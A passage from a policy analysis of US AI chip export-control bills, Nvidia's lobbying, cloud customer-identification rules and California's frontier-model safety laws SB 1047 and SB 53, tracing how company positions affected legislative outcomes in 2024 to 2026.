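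Brookings makes two objections that hold even without a shortage. First, a foreign buyer may offer less, or not negotiate at all, if an American company can take over the deal at the last minute. Second, a chip maker that honestly expects no backlog may be wrong, and officials could then accuse it of ignoring signs that became obvious only later. The act adds to this risk by defining a backlog by "commercially standard" delivery times, which two companies could estimate differently. Congress could have answered the second objection with a clearer definition and protection for forecasts made in good faith. The first is harder to answer, because discouraging some foreign sales was part of the act's purpose.

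Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, has long made the broader argument that sales keep Chinese companies dependent on American technology, while bans push them to buy from Chinese competitors such as Huawei. Critics answer that powerful chips help Chinese developers and the Chinese military immediately, whereas dependence might bring benefits later or never. Evidence from 2026 slightly weakens Huang's argument, because sales can hardly create dependence if Chinese companies don't buy the chips. After the US government licensed sales of the H200, an older Nvidia chip, Nvidia said the licences had attracted little interest. H200 sales in China brought in less than 1% of its data centre revenue in the second quarter.

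### How the act left the 2025 defence bill

The Senate had passed the act, but the House had no equivalent provision, so the leaders negotiating the final defence bill would decide whether to include it. Nvidia focused its lobbying on them and on the president. In November the White House reportedly asked members of Congress to oppose the act, according to Stocktwits' *Nvidia May Have Just Scored Big In DC*. TechRadar's *Nvidia boss Jensen Huang steers Trump, Congress against AI chip limits* reports that Huang met President Trump early in December to argue against the act, and that lawmakers removed it from the bill soon afterwards.

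Huang also met privately with Republican senators. One of them, Mike Rounds, told Fortune (2025) that the discussion was "very healthy" and that Nvidia understood the need for export controls. The National (2025) reported that Huang signed autographs at the Capitol that week, while Democratic senator Elizabeth Warren demanded that he testify publicly under oath.

The White House had reportedly begun opposing the act before Huang met Trump, and administration officials had argued for months that the United States should maximise its share of the world chip market. Huang may have strengthened a view that the president already held, or only encouraged him to act on it.

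Nvidia's lobbying budget explains even less. The company reported spending $1.25 million in the second quarter of 2026, when chip bills were again before Congress, less than either Anthropic or Amazon. These figures are not direct evidence about 2025, but they give little reason to think that Nvidia won by outspending its opponents, and a chief executive can speak with a president at almost no cost.

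One day after the victory, senators introduced another bill against chip sales to China, The Edge Singapore reported. But Trump approved H200 sales to China in return for 25% of the revenue, an arrangement that members of the U.S. House of Representatives called likely illegal in a letter. The approval required an adequate supply of the chips in the United States. The administration thus adopted something like the act's main principle, but could interpret or drop it without asking Congress.

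### The three bills of 2026

In 2026, supporters of tighter controls brought forward three bills with different purposes. *US House set to consider defense bill with new China chip restrictions* (Shepardson and Freifeld, 2026) and *AI export controls debate rages as Trump, Xi meet* (Roll Call, 2026) describe the bills' main terms.

| Bill and Senate sponsor | What it requires | Who bears most of the burden |
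|---|---|---|
| AI Overwatch Act (Jim Banks) | No sales of chips at the level of Nvidia's Blackwell to China and other countries of concern for at least 18 months; a say for Congress over advanced chip exports | Nvidia and other AI chip makers |
| Chip Security Act (Tom Cotton) | A way to track the location of advanced chips; exporters must report diversion or tampering | Chip makers and exporters |
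| MATCH Act (Pete Ricketts) | Joint controls with allies on chip-making equipment; American controls on allied companies if their governments do not act | Equipment makers, above all the Dutch company ASML |

The AI Overwatch Act would restrict the president at least as much as it would restrict Nvidia. Existing controls already bar China from buying Nvidia's most advanced chips, but the administration can relax them, as it did for the H200. The act's statutory ban would remove that option for 18 months. Nvidia would lose possible future Blackwell sales in China, but no current legal sales.

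The Chip Security Act addresses smuggling. A chip's location can be checked roughly by timing its replies to a server in a known place. A signal in optical fibre travels about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so a chip that answers a server in Singapore within 10 milliseconds, round trip, must be within 1,000 kilometres of it. A chip in Beijing, about 4,500 kilometres away, would need at least 45 milliseconds. Smugglers can't make a chip seem closer than it is, because they can only delay its reply. The method would not catch a Chinese company that rents a chip in a permitted location over the internet, although the final defence bill also directs the Commerce Department to require licences for remote access.

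The MATCH Act's sponsors want allied governments to stop their companies from selling chip-making equipment to adversaries' factories. If an ally refuses, the United States would impose its own licensing rules on that ally's companies, based on the American components and know-how in their machines. The Dutch government objected on ASML's behalf. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official under President Biden, told Shepardson and Freifeld that the version in the defence bill was softer than the original but would still block several important tools that companies can currently sell to China.

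### Company positions in 2026

Most of the industry opposed the new bills. On 3 September trade groups led by the Information Technology Industry Council, whose members include Nvidia, AMD, OpenAI and Google, urged congressional leaders to leave the Chip Security Act out of the defence bill. They argued that even the impression of deeper government control would make foreign customers distrust American technology. Their letter also criticised the MATCH Act for its effect on diplomacy with allies. Some of the council's members, such as OpenAI, have much less at stake in chip exports than Nvidia.

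Roll Call names Anthropic as the notable exception among major AI companies. Amodei has said that the United States should not sell powerful chips or chip-making equipment to China, according to EconoTimes' *NVIDIA’s Huang Defends Permitted China Chip Sales as Lawmakers Scrutinize Export Controls* (2026). That position covers the aims of at least two of the bills. Anthropic also loses little by taking it, because the company sells neither product and gains if Chinese developers have less computing power.

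Microsoft and Amazon, the best-known corporate supporters of the GAIN AI Act, did not play the same role in 2026. Their incentives had changed, since none of the three bills gave American buyers priority and the tracking rules could add work for anyone operating chips abroad. This suggests that the two companies had supported the 2025 act mainly for its benefits to buyers. If so, their support did not extend to export controls in general, and a sponsor could not count on it for the next bill.

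Despite this opposition, the bills advanced. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved a version of the Chip Security Act in March by 42 votes to 0. By September Roger Wicker, the Republican who chairs the Senate Armed Services Committee, had agreed to add it to a large package of amendments to the defence bill. The package also included the MATCH Act. Democrats then used Xi Jinping's state visit to Washington that month to demand votes.

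### Diverted chips and Nvidia's change of position

Smuggling cases had given supporters of these bills a practical argument. In November 2025 the Justice Department arrested two Americans and accused them of conspiring to illegally export Nvidia chips to China. After another case involving the server maker Super Micro, Banks and Warren asked the Commerce Department to stop exports of Nvidia chips to China and Southeast Asia. They disputed Nvidia's statement that it had not known about the diversion, according to Tom's Hardware's *US Senators call for a halt to Nvidia GPU exports*.

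The most damaging investigation concerned Megaspeed, a Singapore company that bought Nvidia chips. A federal indictment alleges that Megaspeed helped divert technology to China, which the company denies. In November 2026 the public learned that Huang had had an undisclosed relationship with a former Megaspeed executive. American officials accuse the former executive of links to Chinese intelligence, though the intelligence agencies have made no official determination. Beijing rejects the accusation, and Huang denies sharing sensitive information.

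The episode quickly affected Congress. Huang resigned, and on 12 November House Speaker Mike Johnson said consensus was growing on limiting chip exports to China, according to CNA's *China's access to Nvidia chips in doubt as curbs gain traction* (2026). On 24 November, Talking Points Memo's *Why Republicans Joining Dems in Pledges to Go After Chip Export Controls* (2026) reported that a bill might attract enough votes to override a veto. *Trump Just Got Handed a Warning From Both Parties* (Nash, 2026) added that the Commerce Department had restricted seven Asian firms while federal investigators looked into rerouted chips.

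Nvidia began to make concessions while Huang was away, announcing that it had stopped shipping the H200 and some other chips to China, although it had permission to sell them. Huang returned after 11 days, with Trump's encouragement. On 30 November the company promised stricter checks on who uses its chips through smaller cloud providers, and said it would support efforts by Congress to limit which chips, and how many, companies may export to countries of concern. Stepansky (2026) called this a pivot in *Nvidia touts new export control as Huang readies for US Congress hearings*.

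The pivot was real but narrow. Nvidia had already accepted the general idea of export controls in 2025, while it was fighting the GAIN AI Act. It now accepted that Congress could set the limits, instead of an administration that had been friendlier to the company, but it endorsed no particular bill. A day later, Huang told House members in a written statement that a ban on all chip sales would speed up China's domestic industry, and ABC News' *Jensen Huang has argued chip sales to China will help the US* (2026) described him as standing firm. Nvidia's position is closer to dropped opposition than to endorsement on the scale of buy-in.

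Nvidia had a reason to soften its position before January, when Democrats would take over the committees. Warren was in line to chair the Senate Banking Committee, which handles export controls, and was promising aggressive action on AI. If the December measures failed, the next ones could be stricter.

The Senate Banking Committee had been seeking Huang's testimony since well before the scandal. A letter from the committee (2026) invited him to a hearing in June on export controls and Nvidia's business in China. When he testified on 3 December, both Republicans and Democrats attacked him. The chairman, Tim Scott, said that if advanced chips were reaching China, "that door must be slammed shut" (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*). Huang said he believed that smugglers were getting computers with Nvidia chips into China,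 but maintained that his company had followed the rules. *Jensen Huang hearing* (Mollman and Feldman, 2026) reports that senators raised the possibility of subpoenaing Nvidia's board.

Huang's account of Megaspeed also became more cautious. On 1 December he wrote that, to the best of his knowledge, Megaspeed had not diverted chips. His statement for 3 December said only that he "did not believe" it was doing so. Hanson (2026), in *Jensen Huang shifts Megaspeed defense ahead of Senate testimony*, observes that a later finding of diversion would not contradict the second version. Brian Mast, the Republican chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, noticed the change. Chip makers would need his support to weaken a bill.

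### The defence bill in December 2026

Shortly before he opened the hearing, Scott approved the three bills, which allowed the negotiators to include them in the defence bill. The House published the defence bill's final text on 8 December, and it included all three. On 9 December The Business Times' *New export controls put on fast track after Jensen Huang hearing* (2026) reported that Congress was on track to pass them within days. The floor votes and the president's decision were still to come.

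The main danger to the chip measures may have come from elsewhere in the bill. Lee (2026) explains in *House Passes $1.15 Trillion Defense Spending Bill* that the House passed its earlier version in July by only 216 votes to 212 because most Democrats objected to Trump's war in Iran. Senate Democrats had blocked their chamber's version for the same reason. The negotiators therefore needed Democratic votes, and leading Democrats had publicly demanded the chip bills. Including them may have been one of the concessions needed to pass a defence bill at all.

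### Comparing 2025 and 2026

Almost every condition that might affect a chip bill changed between the two years.

| | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Text | Priority for American buyers, with an exemption for trusted cloud operators | A temporary ban on top chips, location tracking, and controls on equipment |
| Company supporters | Microsoft, Amazon (privately) and Anthropic | Anthropic; Nvidia accepted limits in principle on 30 November |
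| Support in the House | No matching provision in its defence bill | A 42–0 committee vote for chip tracking; the Speaker saw growing consensus |
| Nvidia's standing | Senators welcomed Huang to private talks | Both parties questioned his credibility in public |
| Public attention | Mostly specialists and the business press | A national scandal, weeks after an election in which AI was an issue |
| White House | Reportedly asked Congress to drop the act | Defended Huang and its own record, but reportedly ran no similar campaign |

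In 2025, support from two of the largest technology companies and a leading AI developer did not save a measure that the president opposed. This fits the finding by Baumgartner and colleagues that the administration's position matters far more than advocates' resources. In 2026, three measures got further with fewer corporate supporters and despite organised opposition from trade groups. Company endorsements were therefore not enough to get a measure into the final text in 2025, and were not necessary for that in 2026.

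But the comparison can't show that company support has no effect, because the two cases differ in at least six ways, too many to isolate the effect of any one difference. The GAIN AI Act might have failed in the Senate without support from Microsoft and Amazon, and the 2026 bills might have passed months earlier with it.

Nvidia's change of position on 30 November came too late to explain the 42–0 vote in March or Wicker's agreement by September. It also came after Johnson described a consensus and Republicans began promising legislation, so it was probably more a result of the bills' progress than a cause of it. It could still have made Scott's decision easier, because he approved the bills that same week. Scott made that decision before the hearing, so Huang's performance there could not have influenced it.

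It is harder to tell how much the scandal mattered. Two of the bills were in the Senate's package before the scandal broke, but the GAIN AI Act had passed the full Senate and still disappeared in the final negotiations. The 2026 bills had more support in the House, which might have protected them even without the scandal. Still, the scandal made it politically risky for a party leader to remove them quietly at Nvidia's request. This fits Culpepper's argument that business loses power as public attention rises. The argument also implies that Nvidia's influence will recover once attention moves on, perhaps while the Commerce Department is writing the detailed rules.

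Counting only which measures survived would also miss influence over their wording. The negotiators softened the MATCH Act, but the public record doesn't show who persuaded them to. The equipment makers, the Dutch government and the administration all had reasons to want it softened. Companies that could no longer keep a measure out of the defence bill may still have made it milder.

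## Customer checks for cloud computing

A Chinese company barred by export controls from buying an advanced AI chip can still rent one in a data centre in Malaysia or Virginia. According to *U.S. lawmakers crack down on smuggled chips* (Rogelberg, 2026), Nvidia's Jensen Huang told senators on 3 December 2026 that there was "largely no difference" between using chips remotely and possessing them.

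For years most such rentals were legal. American export law controls the movement of goods, software and technology, so it generally does not cover access over a network if nothing controlled moves, as the law firm Freshfields explains in *Remote Access or Remote Possibility* (2026). Customer identification rules, which borrow from banks' "know your customer" rules against money laundering, would at least require cloud providers to find out who is renting.

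### What a provider would collect and report

The Commerce Department's proposed rule of January 2024 is probably the fullest American design for checking cloud customers. *Know-Your-Customer Is Coming for the Cloud* (Allison and Triolo, 2024) lists what a provider would have had to collect from a foreign customer: name, address, payment details, telephone number and internet addresses. The provider would also have had to identify the beneficial owner, the person who ultimately owns or controls the account. For example, a company in Singapore with a Singaporean director may belong to a parent in Beijing, which the name on the account would not reveal.

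The duty covered only foreigners, but a provider can't tell foreign customers from American ones without asking, so everyone who opened an account would have had to answer some questions. The draft also covered resellers, which buy computing power in bulk and rent it out under their own name. Otherwise, a customer could have stayed hidden by renting from a reseller.

The provider would also have had to tell the department within 15 days of learning that a foreign customer was going to train a large AI model that could help with cyber-attacks. The report would have covered the expected computing power, the start and end dates, details of the model, and the customer's security, including any breach that might have exposed model weights.

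President Biden's executive order of October 2023 set a provisional threshold for "large" of 10²⁶ operations in total, on a cluster that could perform 10²⁰ operations a second. Nvidia's H100, the leading AI chip at the time, performs about 10¹⁵ operations a second, so such a cluster would contain around 100,000 of them. At full speed, it would reach the threshold in 10⁶ seconds, or just under 12 days. Actual training achieves perhaps 40% of full speed, so it would take about 29 days.

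A provider knows how many chips a customer uses and for how long, so it can estimate the size of a job without reading the customer's data. It knows much less about the model. Allison and Triolo expected providers to rely on customers for information about safety tests and past breaches, and the customers of most interest to the government have the most reason to lie. A customer could also split a training run between two providers so that neither saw a job above the threshold, though this would slow the training.

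If the department had learned that a customer was a malicious hacker, or came from a country with a history of sponsoring such hackers, it could have ordered the provider to close the account or refuse to open one. The draft called these orders "special measures".

Janet Egan and Lennart Heim had argued for this kind of control in *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*, published in October 2023. A government can't easily recall a chip after export, but it can have a provider suspend a rental at any time or limit how much computing power a customer gets. Egan and Heim wanted officials to set the scheme's computing threshold with industry and adjust it as the technology changed, so that ordinary developers stayed outside the scheme.

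### From Microsoft's proposal to the draft rule

The policy began as a response to hacking. In January 2021, at the end of his first term, President Trump ordered the Commerce Department to make cloud companies verify their foreign customers. The Russian hackers behind the SolarWinds breach had worked partly through cloud services. Allison and Triolo report that the effort stalled early in Biden's term amid resistance from industry.

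Microsoft then backed customer checks in Brad Smith's *Governing AI* (2023), published that May. It proposed three duties under the name "KY3C". Developers of powerful models would have to know the cloud their models ran on. In sensitive uses, the company dealing directly with a customer would have to know that customer. Labels would let the public recognise AI-generated content.

Smith repeated the proposal more cautiously to a Senate subcommittee in September. His testimony, *Developing and Deploying AI Responsibly* (2023), suggested that it "might be appropriate" to require cloud operators to know who was using a highly capable model, at least in high-risk or sensitive cases. He was firmer about licensing, saying that developers of such models "should have an obligation" to know their cloud, which would require them to use licensed cloud infrastructure. Licensing could also raise costs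 for Microsoft's smaller rivals.

Biden's order of 30 October 2023 added reporting on foreign training runs to the identity checks Trump had ordered, and the Commerce Department combined both in a draft rule in January 2024. The draft differed noticeably from what Microsoft had described.

| | Microsoft's proposals, 2023 | Commerce's draft, January 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Whose identity | People using a highly capable model, at least in high-risk or sensitive cases | Foreign customers of almost any rented computing, including free trials |
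| Who checks | The developer, application provider or cloud operator, depending on who deals with the customer | The cloud provider and its resellers |
| Licence for the provider | Yes, to host highly capable models | No |

The draft was so broad because it had several purposes. Allison and Triolo identify three: keeping hackers off American servers, closing the gap that cloud rental leaves in chip controls, and watching for dangerous models. A hacker may need only one cheap server for an afternoon, while a company training a frontier model needs thousands of chips for weeks. Identity checks on every small account therefore help against hackers but do very little for the other two purposes.

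### The comments of April 2024

The comment period closed on 29 April 2024. Microsoft asked the department to narrow the data providers would have to collect. The Internet Infrastructure Coalition, a trade association whose members include web hosts and data centre operators, objected on behalf of smaller providers. Other trade associations sent a joint letter asking for changes. Complaints about such a rule can concern its aim, scope or cost, and each kind needs a different answer.

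Few companies will argue openly that hackers should be able to rent servers anonymously, so those that disagree with the aim tend to question whether the rule would work. A competent hacker can use a stolen identity, and a foreign one can rent from a provider outside American jurisdiction. Allison and Triolo also thought it unclear whether the reports would contain enough information for officials to judge a risk. These doubts are a stronger objection to the identity checks than to the training reports, because very few providers can supply 100,000 chips.

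Foreign governments objected more directly to the rule's aim. Amazon, Microsoft and Google held about two-thirds of a world cloud market worth roughly $180 billion, so the rule would have sent Washington confidential details about many foreign developers. A group of French AI experts warned President Macron that the rule could "reinforce American dominance". Allison and Triolo suggested that developers might instead report to their own governments, which would share selected information, while cloud companies only confirmed that the reports had been made. The Commerce Department could not have created this arrangement just by redrafting the rule.

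The arguments about scope concerned two parts of the text. One was the definition of the service, which covered rented processing, storage and networks on which customers could run their own software, from a hobbyist's web server to a frontier training cluster. The department could have applied the checks only above a certain amount of computing power, but hackers would then have stayed below that threshold. Narrowing the definition would in effect have meant giving up one of the rule's purposes.

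Microsoft also wanted the rule to require less data. The draft's list included the internet addresses from which a customer used the account, with the date and time of each access. Such logs help investigators after an attack, but they also reveal a lot about innocent customers and create another store of personal data that thieves could steal. The department could have dropped some items without weakening the rule much, since a name, a verified document and a payment record provide most of the information needed to identify a customer.

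Customer checks take up a larger share of revenue when the customer spends less. If verifying a passport costs $3, the check takes 60% of the revenue from a customer who rents a $5 server for one month, and some customers will leave rather than send a passport. For a $50 million training contract, the cost is negligible. Small web hosts mostly sell cheap rentals, so the coalition's objection had a real basis, even if its members also disliked regulation in general.

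The draft did allow a provider to be exempted from the identity checks if it ran an adequate programme to detect and deter abuse. Smith had told the Senate that leading cloud companies already used automated tools to look for malicious users, disable their accounts and screen new ones. An exemption for this work was more useful to Microsoft than to a web host with a dozen employees.

### Support for the idea and for the text

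In 2023, Microsoft supported customer checks for powerful models in sensitive cases. The government then proposed checks for nearly all rented computing, and in 2024 Microsoft asked for changes to the data that providers would have to collect. The two positions are compatible. An official who had counted Microsoft as a supporter would have been right about the aim, but Microsoft had not specified which data providers should collect.

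Microsoft's earlier support still had some value. A company that has told the Senate that the best providers already look for bad actors can't easily claim later that no provider could do so. The argument then moves from whether to have a rule to what the rule should contain, which officials can negotiate. The coalition's smaller members had never made such a statement, and Microsoft's endorsement couldn't commit them to its position.

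The department could have tested Microsoft's support better by circulating a draft clause in 2023 with the list of data and the definition of the service. It would then have learned about the disagreement before it published anything. Early consultation does risk hearing mostly from the largest companies, because small ones usually lack the staff to take part.

### The end of the 2024 rule

Allison and Triolo predicted in April 2024 that complaints from industry and allies would probably not stop the rule, but they expected some exemptions and a lighter burden. The department planned to finish the rule by the end of the year but had not done so when Biden left office. Trump repealed the 2023 order in January 2025, as Caixin Global's *US House Passes Bill to Curb China's Cloud Access to AI Chips* (2026) notes, and no final rule seems to have followed.

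The repeal removed the basis for reports on training runs but did not affect the identity checks, which rested on Trump's own 2021 order. The new administration was therefore free to finish work on the identity checks.

The public record isn't enough to establish that the comments stopped the rule. They gave the department difficult questions to answer in the last months of an administration, when a delay of a few months was enough to keep it from finishing the rule. But the department might have run out of time even with more favorable comments. Its draft had come three years after Trump's order, and it was also preparing the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing scheme for chips that it issued in January 2025.

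### The Remote Access Security Act

Meanwhile, a bill in Congress, the Remote Access Security Act, would let the Commerce Department treat remote use of a controlled item much like an export of it. The department would first have to determine that the use "could pose a serious risk" to national security or foreign policy, according to the law firm Baker McKenzie's *US House Passes Remote Access Security Act*. The office of Senator McCormick (2025), the Republican who leads the Senate version with the Democrat Ron Wyden, gives the example of a Chinese firm that wants to rent a cluster of controlled chips in an overseas data centre. The department could require a licence for such a rental.

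The act would give providers a strong reason to check passports, though it does not mention such checks. Freshfields explains that the act would cover a provider that was merely negligent about who was using its chips, so a provider that never asked could hardly plead ignorance.

The House passed a version of the act in 2024, but it died in the Senate without a vote. The House passed the act again on 12 January 2026 by 369 votes to 22, after a 51–0 committee vote. The bill then went to the Senate Banking Committee, as the law firm Latham & Watkins notes, and at the end of July the Senate had still not voted on it.

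Advocacy groups did much of the visible campaigning. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Remote Access Security Act Letter to Senate* (2026) urged Senate leaders and the committee's two senior members to prioritize the bill, and FDD Action's *H.R. 2683 / S. 3519, Remote Access Security Act* (2026) endorsed it in June. The think tank IAPS supports the bill's aim but argues in *Remote Access Security Act (RASA)* that the Senate text defines cloud services too narrowly.

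The largest cloud providers do not appear to have taken a public position on the act, though they have reasons to dislike it. Crowell & Moring's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act* (2026) warns that it could "significantly disrupt" compliance systems that companies built on nearly twenty years of assurance that cloud computing is not an export. In its 2025 comments to the White House, Google asked for lighter export rules on American cloud companies. But a company that openly opposed the act would seem to be defending Chinese customers.

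The act also leaves nearly everything to later rules, including which chips, customers and countries it would cover. A company that can't yet tell what a law will require, and expects another chance to comment, has good reason to stay silent. The 369 votes are therefore little evidence of how hard companies will fight the details.

The Cloud Security Act, a smaller bill that Democrat Josh Gottheimer and Republican John Moolenaar introduced in June 2026, would be much less demanding for providers. It would let them voluntarily report suspected misuse to the Commerce Department. IANS's *Cloud bill targets China AI loophole* (2026) quotes Gottheimer as offering companies "the legal clarity they need to do the right thing". The bill resembles the 2015 cybersecurity law, which protected companies that shared information and required nothing of them. Providers could easily support it, but the least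 careful ones would be the least likely to report anything.

The Remote Access Security Act was not among the chip measures expected in the Senate's defence bill in July, according to a news report posted by the office of Senator Banks (2026), *Tech*. But the final defence text of 8 December directs the Commerce Department to require licences for remote access. This goes further than the act, which would have let the department decide whether to require them.

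### The November 2026 rule

By then, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) had already released a rule on rented chips. It was released on 16 November and took effect three days later. BIS relied on existing export control law and issued the rule without seeking comments beforehand. The Information's *Commerce Department Finalizing Long-Awaited AI Remote Access Rule* had reported that the rule could help the department answer its critics. Huang had resigned from Nvidia days earlier.

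The rule controls the chips that go into a data centre. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), anyone who exports an advanced chip, or transfers it abroad, needs a licence if they know it will serve a data centre with significant Chinese customers. "Chinese" includes a subsidiary anywhere whose ultimate parent is headquartered in China, and the rule treats Macau and other countries under an American arms embargo the same way.

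"Significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance. That measure multiplies a chip's speed, in trillions of operations a second, by the number of bits in each operation. An H100 scores about 989 × 16, or 15,800, so the limit is roughly 760 H100s. Running at 40% of full speed, 760 chips would need more than ten years to complete a training run at the threshold in Biden's order. The 2026 rule therefore covers far smaller customers than the 2024 training reports would have. Networked data centres count as one, so an operator can't stay below the limit by spreading a customer across several of them.

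Customer identification returned because of this test. *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026) reports that a data centre must perform "robust due diligence" on its customers, including their direct and indirect owners. A January 2026 rule in the Federal Register had already made "rigorous" customer checks a condition for selling certain chips to China. Under that rule, the buyer in China must screen remote users, so the United States depends on that buyer to keep other Chinese organisations out.

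The new rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. Companies with American headquarters are exempt from this requirement if the monthly reports are filed, according to Stan (2026), in *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*. The exemption helps Amazon, Google and Microsoft compete with local cloud providers, much as the GAIN AI Act's exemption for trusted operators would have done. The three companies may have asked for it, but the administration had its own reasons to include it, since it wants to spread American cloud services abroad.

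Companies had less opportunity to influence this text than the 2024 one, at least through formal channels. BIS (2026) announced, unusually, that the Treasury Department and the National Security Council had ordered the rule and written it themselves. A company that had spent years building relations with BIS staff may have been talking to the wrong office. The rule is already in force, although public comments are open until 19 January 2027. Data centres already serving significant Chinese customers have 90 days, until about 17 February, to obtain a licence.

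Nvidia had started setting its own conditions shortly before, reportedly telling foreign cloud providers to earn at least 51% of their revenue outside China (Udinmwen, 2026, *Nvidia targets China's AI workarounds by imposing strict limits*). Such a limit is easy to check from a company's accounts, but it reveals little about who uses the chips. A provider with 49% of its revenue from China would pass, even if its Chinese customers rented all its most powerful machines.

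The November rule does not cover data centres inside the United States, where no chip has to cross a border. Rogelberg cites an estimate by the Center for Technology and Statecraft, a research group, that these data centres supply about 13% of the American computing power China uses remotely. Most of that share probably goes to ByteDance, the Chinese company that created TikTok. The group's central estimate is that ByteDance will be renting the equivalent of 60,000 top Nvidia chips from American providers by the end of 2026, within a range of 10,000 to 200,000. Some of that computing power may serve TikTok's American business, in which ByteDance still holds a stake, rather than Chinese AI research.

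There is a security case for leaving these rentals legal. The Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, wrote in May that Chinese companies probably prefer data centres outside the United States because American agencies can gather intelligence more easily inside the country. The US government may therefore be better off if these companies rent from a data centre in Virginia rather than Malaysia, since it could also order the provider to cut off access. But that advantage depends on the provider knowing who its customer is and telling the government about large training runs, as the 2024 draft would have required.

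## Safety and security laws for frontier models

Governments can use customer checks to learn who is training a large model, but the checks don't affect how the developer guards the finished weights or whether it discloses a theft. California, New York and Illinois have passed laws on developers' duties in these areas, and Congress has considered several bills. Frontier developers mostly opposed the first of these proposals in 2024, but by September 2026 OpenAI was asking Congress for mandatory rules.

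### SB 1047

Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator in California, introduced SB 1047 in February 2024. It covered models whose training took more than 10²⁶ operations and cost over $100 million. The bill would have required their developers to take reasonable care to prevent "critical harms", such as mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage from a cyber-attack on infrastructure.

Before training a covered model, a developer would have had to protect it against theft and misuse, including by "advanced persistent threats", meaning patient, well-funded attackers such as intelligence agencies. Defending against such attackers points towards SL4 or SL5 on RAND's scale, although the bill required only protection appropriate to the risk. The developer would also have needed a way to shut the model down completely. Cloud providers would have had to identify any customer renting enough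 computing power to train a covered model.

Anthropic told Wiener in July 2024 that it would support the bill if he amended it. It objected to a planned state agency and to the attorney general's power to punish a developer before any harm had occurred. In August Wiener dropped the agency, limited penalties mostly to cases of actual harm or imminent danger, and removed criminal liability for false statements to the state. Anthropic then wrote to Governor Gavin Newsom that the bill's benefits likely outweighed its costs, but that it was not certain of this.

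Among the other large developers, OpenAI opposed the bill, arguing that the federal government should regulate frontier models and that the bill would drive engineers out of California. Google also opposed it, as did Meta, which published its model weights and could not easily control how others used them. Elon Musk, who owned the developer xAI, publicly supported the bill in late August.

Both houses of the California legislature passed SB 1047 comfortably, but Governor Newsom vetoed it on 29 September 2024. He objected mainly that the bill covered models based on their size and cost, so it would burden a large model doing harmless work and miss a small, dangerous one. Senator Wiener had made real concessions and won lukewarm approval from one company. The federal cybersecurity bill of 2012 had also failed despite concessions.

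### SB 53

Newsom asked a group of academics led by Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, Jennifer Tour Chayes of Berkeley and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar of the Carnegie Endowment to propose something better. Their June 2025 report recommended that developers publish more about their safety practices, report incidents, protect whistleblowers and let outsiders check their claims. Wiener rewrote his new bill, SB 53, around these ideas, and Newsom signed it on 29 September 2025, a year after the veto.

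| | SB 1047 (vetoed in 2024) | SB 53 (signed in 2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Companies with the main duties | Developers of models above 10²⁶ operations and $100 million in training costs | Developers of models above 10²⁶ operations with annual revenue over $500 million |
| Core duty | Take reasonable care to prevent critical harm | Publish a safety framework and follow it |
| Model weights | Protect them, including against sophisticated attackers | Describe in the framework how the company secures unreleased weights |
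| Incident reports | Within 72 hours | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger |
| Outside audit | Every year from 2026 | None |
| Maximum penalty | 10% of the model's computing cost, then 30% for later violations | $1 million per violation |

For a model that cost $200 million in computing power to train, the maximum fine for a first violation would have fallen from $20 million to $1 million. SB 53 also lets the developer choose its level of security. If the developer promises protection at about SL2 in its framework and delivers it, it has complied, even if a foreign intelligence service could steal the model's weights.

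The rules on reporting theft changed even more. SB 1047 would have made a developer report stolen weights if the theft clearly raised the risk of critical harm. The codified text of SB 53 (on the legal database Counsel Stack) counts unauthorised access to weights as a critical safety incident only if it "results in death or bodily injury". If a spy agency copies a model and quietly studies it, nobody is injured, so that clause doesn't require the developer to tell California. By the time a stolen model has hurt someone, a report does little to help recover it or warn other developers. SB 53's clause on deception is broader, because it covers some models that deceive their own developers even if nobody gets hurt.

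A summer 2025 version of the bill would also have required outside audits starting in 2030. Wiener removed this requirement in September, after companies had complained for more than a year about audits in similar bills.

### What Anthropic's endorsement added

Anthropic publicly endorsed SB 53 on 8 September 2025, days before the final votes. This went further than its earlier cautious letter and made it the first large developer to endorse the bill. Newsom's decision also changed from 2024, but so did much else, so the endorsement may not explain the different outcome.

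The legislature had passed the stricter bill, SB 1047, a year earlier without a full endorsement from any leading developer, so it hardly needed one to pass a milder bill. The obstacle in 2024 was Newsom, who vetoed SB 1047 even though he knew Anthropic could accept it. A somewhat more supportive letter from the same company seems unlikely to have changed his mind by itself.

The expert report gave Newsom a better reason to sign SB 53. He had commissioned it, its authors were respected in the industry, and the bill followed much of its advice, so a second veto would have meant rejecting his own experts. But the report doesn't fully explain his signature either, because his stated objection to SB 1047, that it singled out models by size, applied nearly as well to SB 53. SB 53 still selects models by computing power and adds a revenue threshold, so it misses a small developer with a dangerous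 model. If size had been the deciding problem, he should have vetoed SB 53 too. More likely, he cared about what each bill would cost companies and how strongly they would oppose it.

AI companies complained much less about California's SB 53 than they had about SB 1047. OpenAI wrote to Newsom in August 2025 asking California to treat companies as compliant if they followed comparable federal or European rules. The final law partly does this by letting developers meet their duty to report incidents through an equivalent federal scheme that the state has approved. After Newsom signed it, OpenAI welcomed the route to harmonisation and Meta called the law a positive step. Trade associations still opposed the bill, which let their members stay out of the argument.

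The narrower text therefore probably mattered most. It removed the reasons OpenAI, Google and Meta had to fight the bill, and losing three opponents was worth more to Newsom than gaining one supporter. This fits a process in which a bill can be blocked at several points. National politics also helped. In July 2025 the U.S. Senate had voted 99 to 1 to drop a proposed ban on state AI laws, and Newsom was presenting California as a counterweight to President Trump.

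Anthropic's endorsement of SB 53 may still have been useful in a smaller way. Trade groups were telling legislators that the bill would hurt innovation, and a company that would have to comply disagreed in public. This was a credible signal that the rule was workable, but endorsing the bill asked little of Anthropic. It already published a safety framework, as did its main competitors, and it described the bill as formalising what they did. Anthropic's influence on the text of SB 1047 in August 2024 is easier to trace than any influence on whether SB 53 became law.

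### New York's RAISE Act

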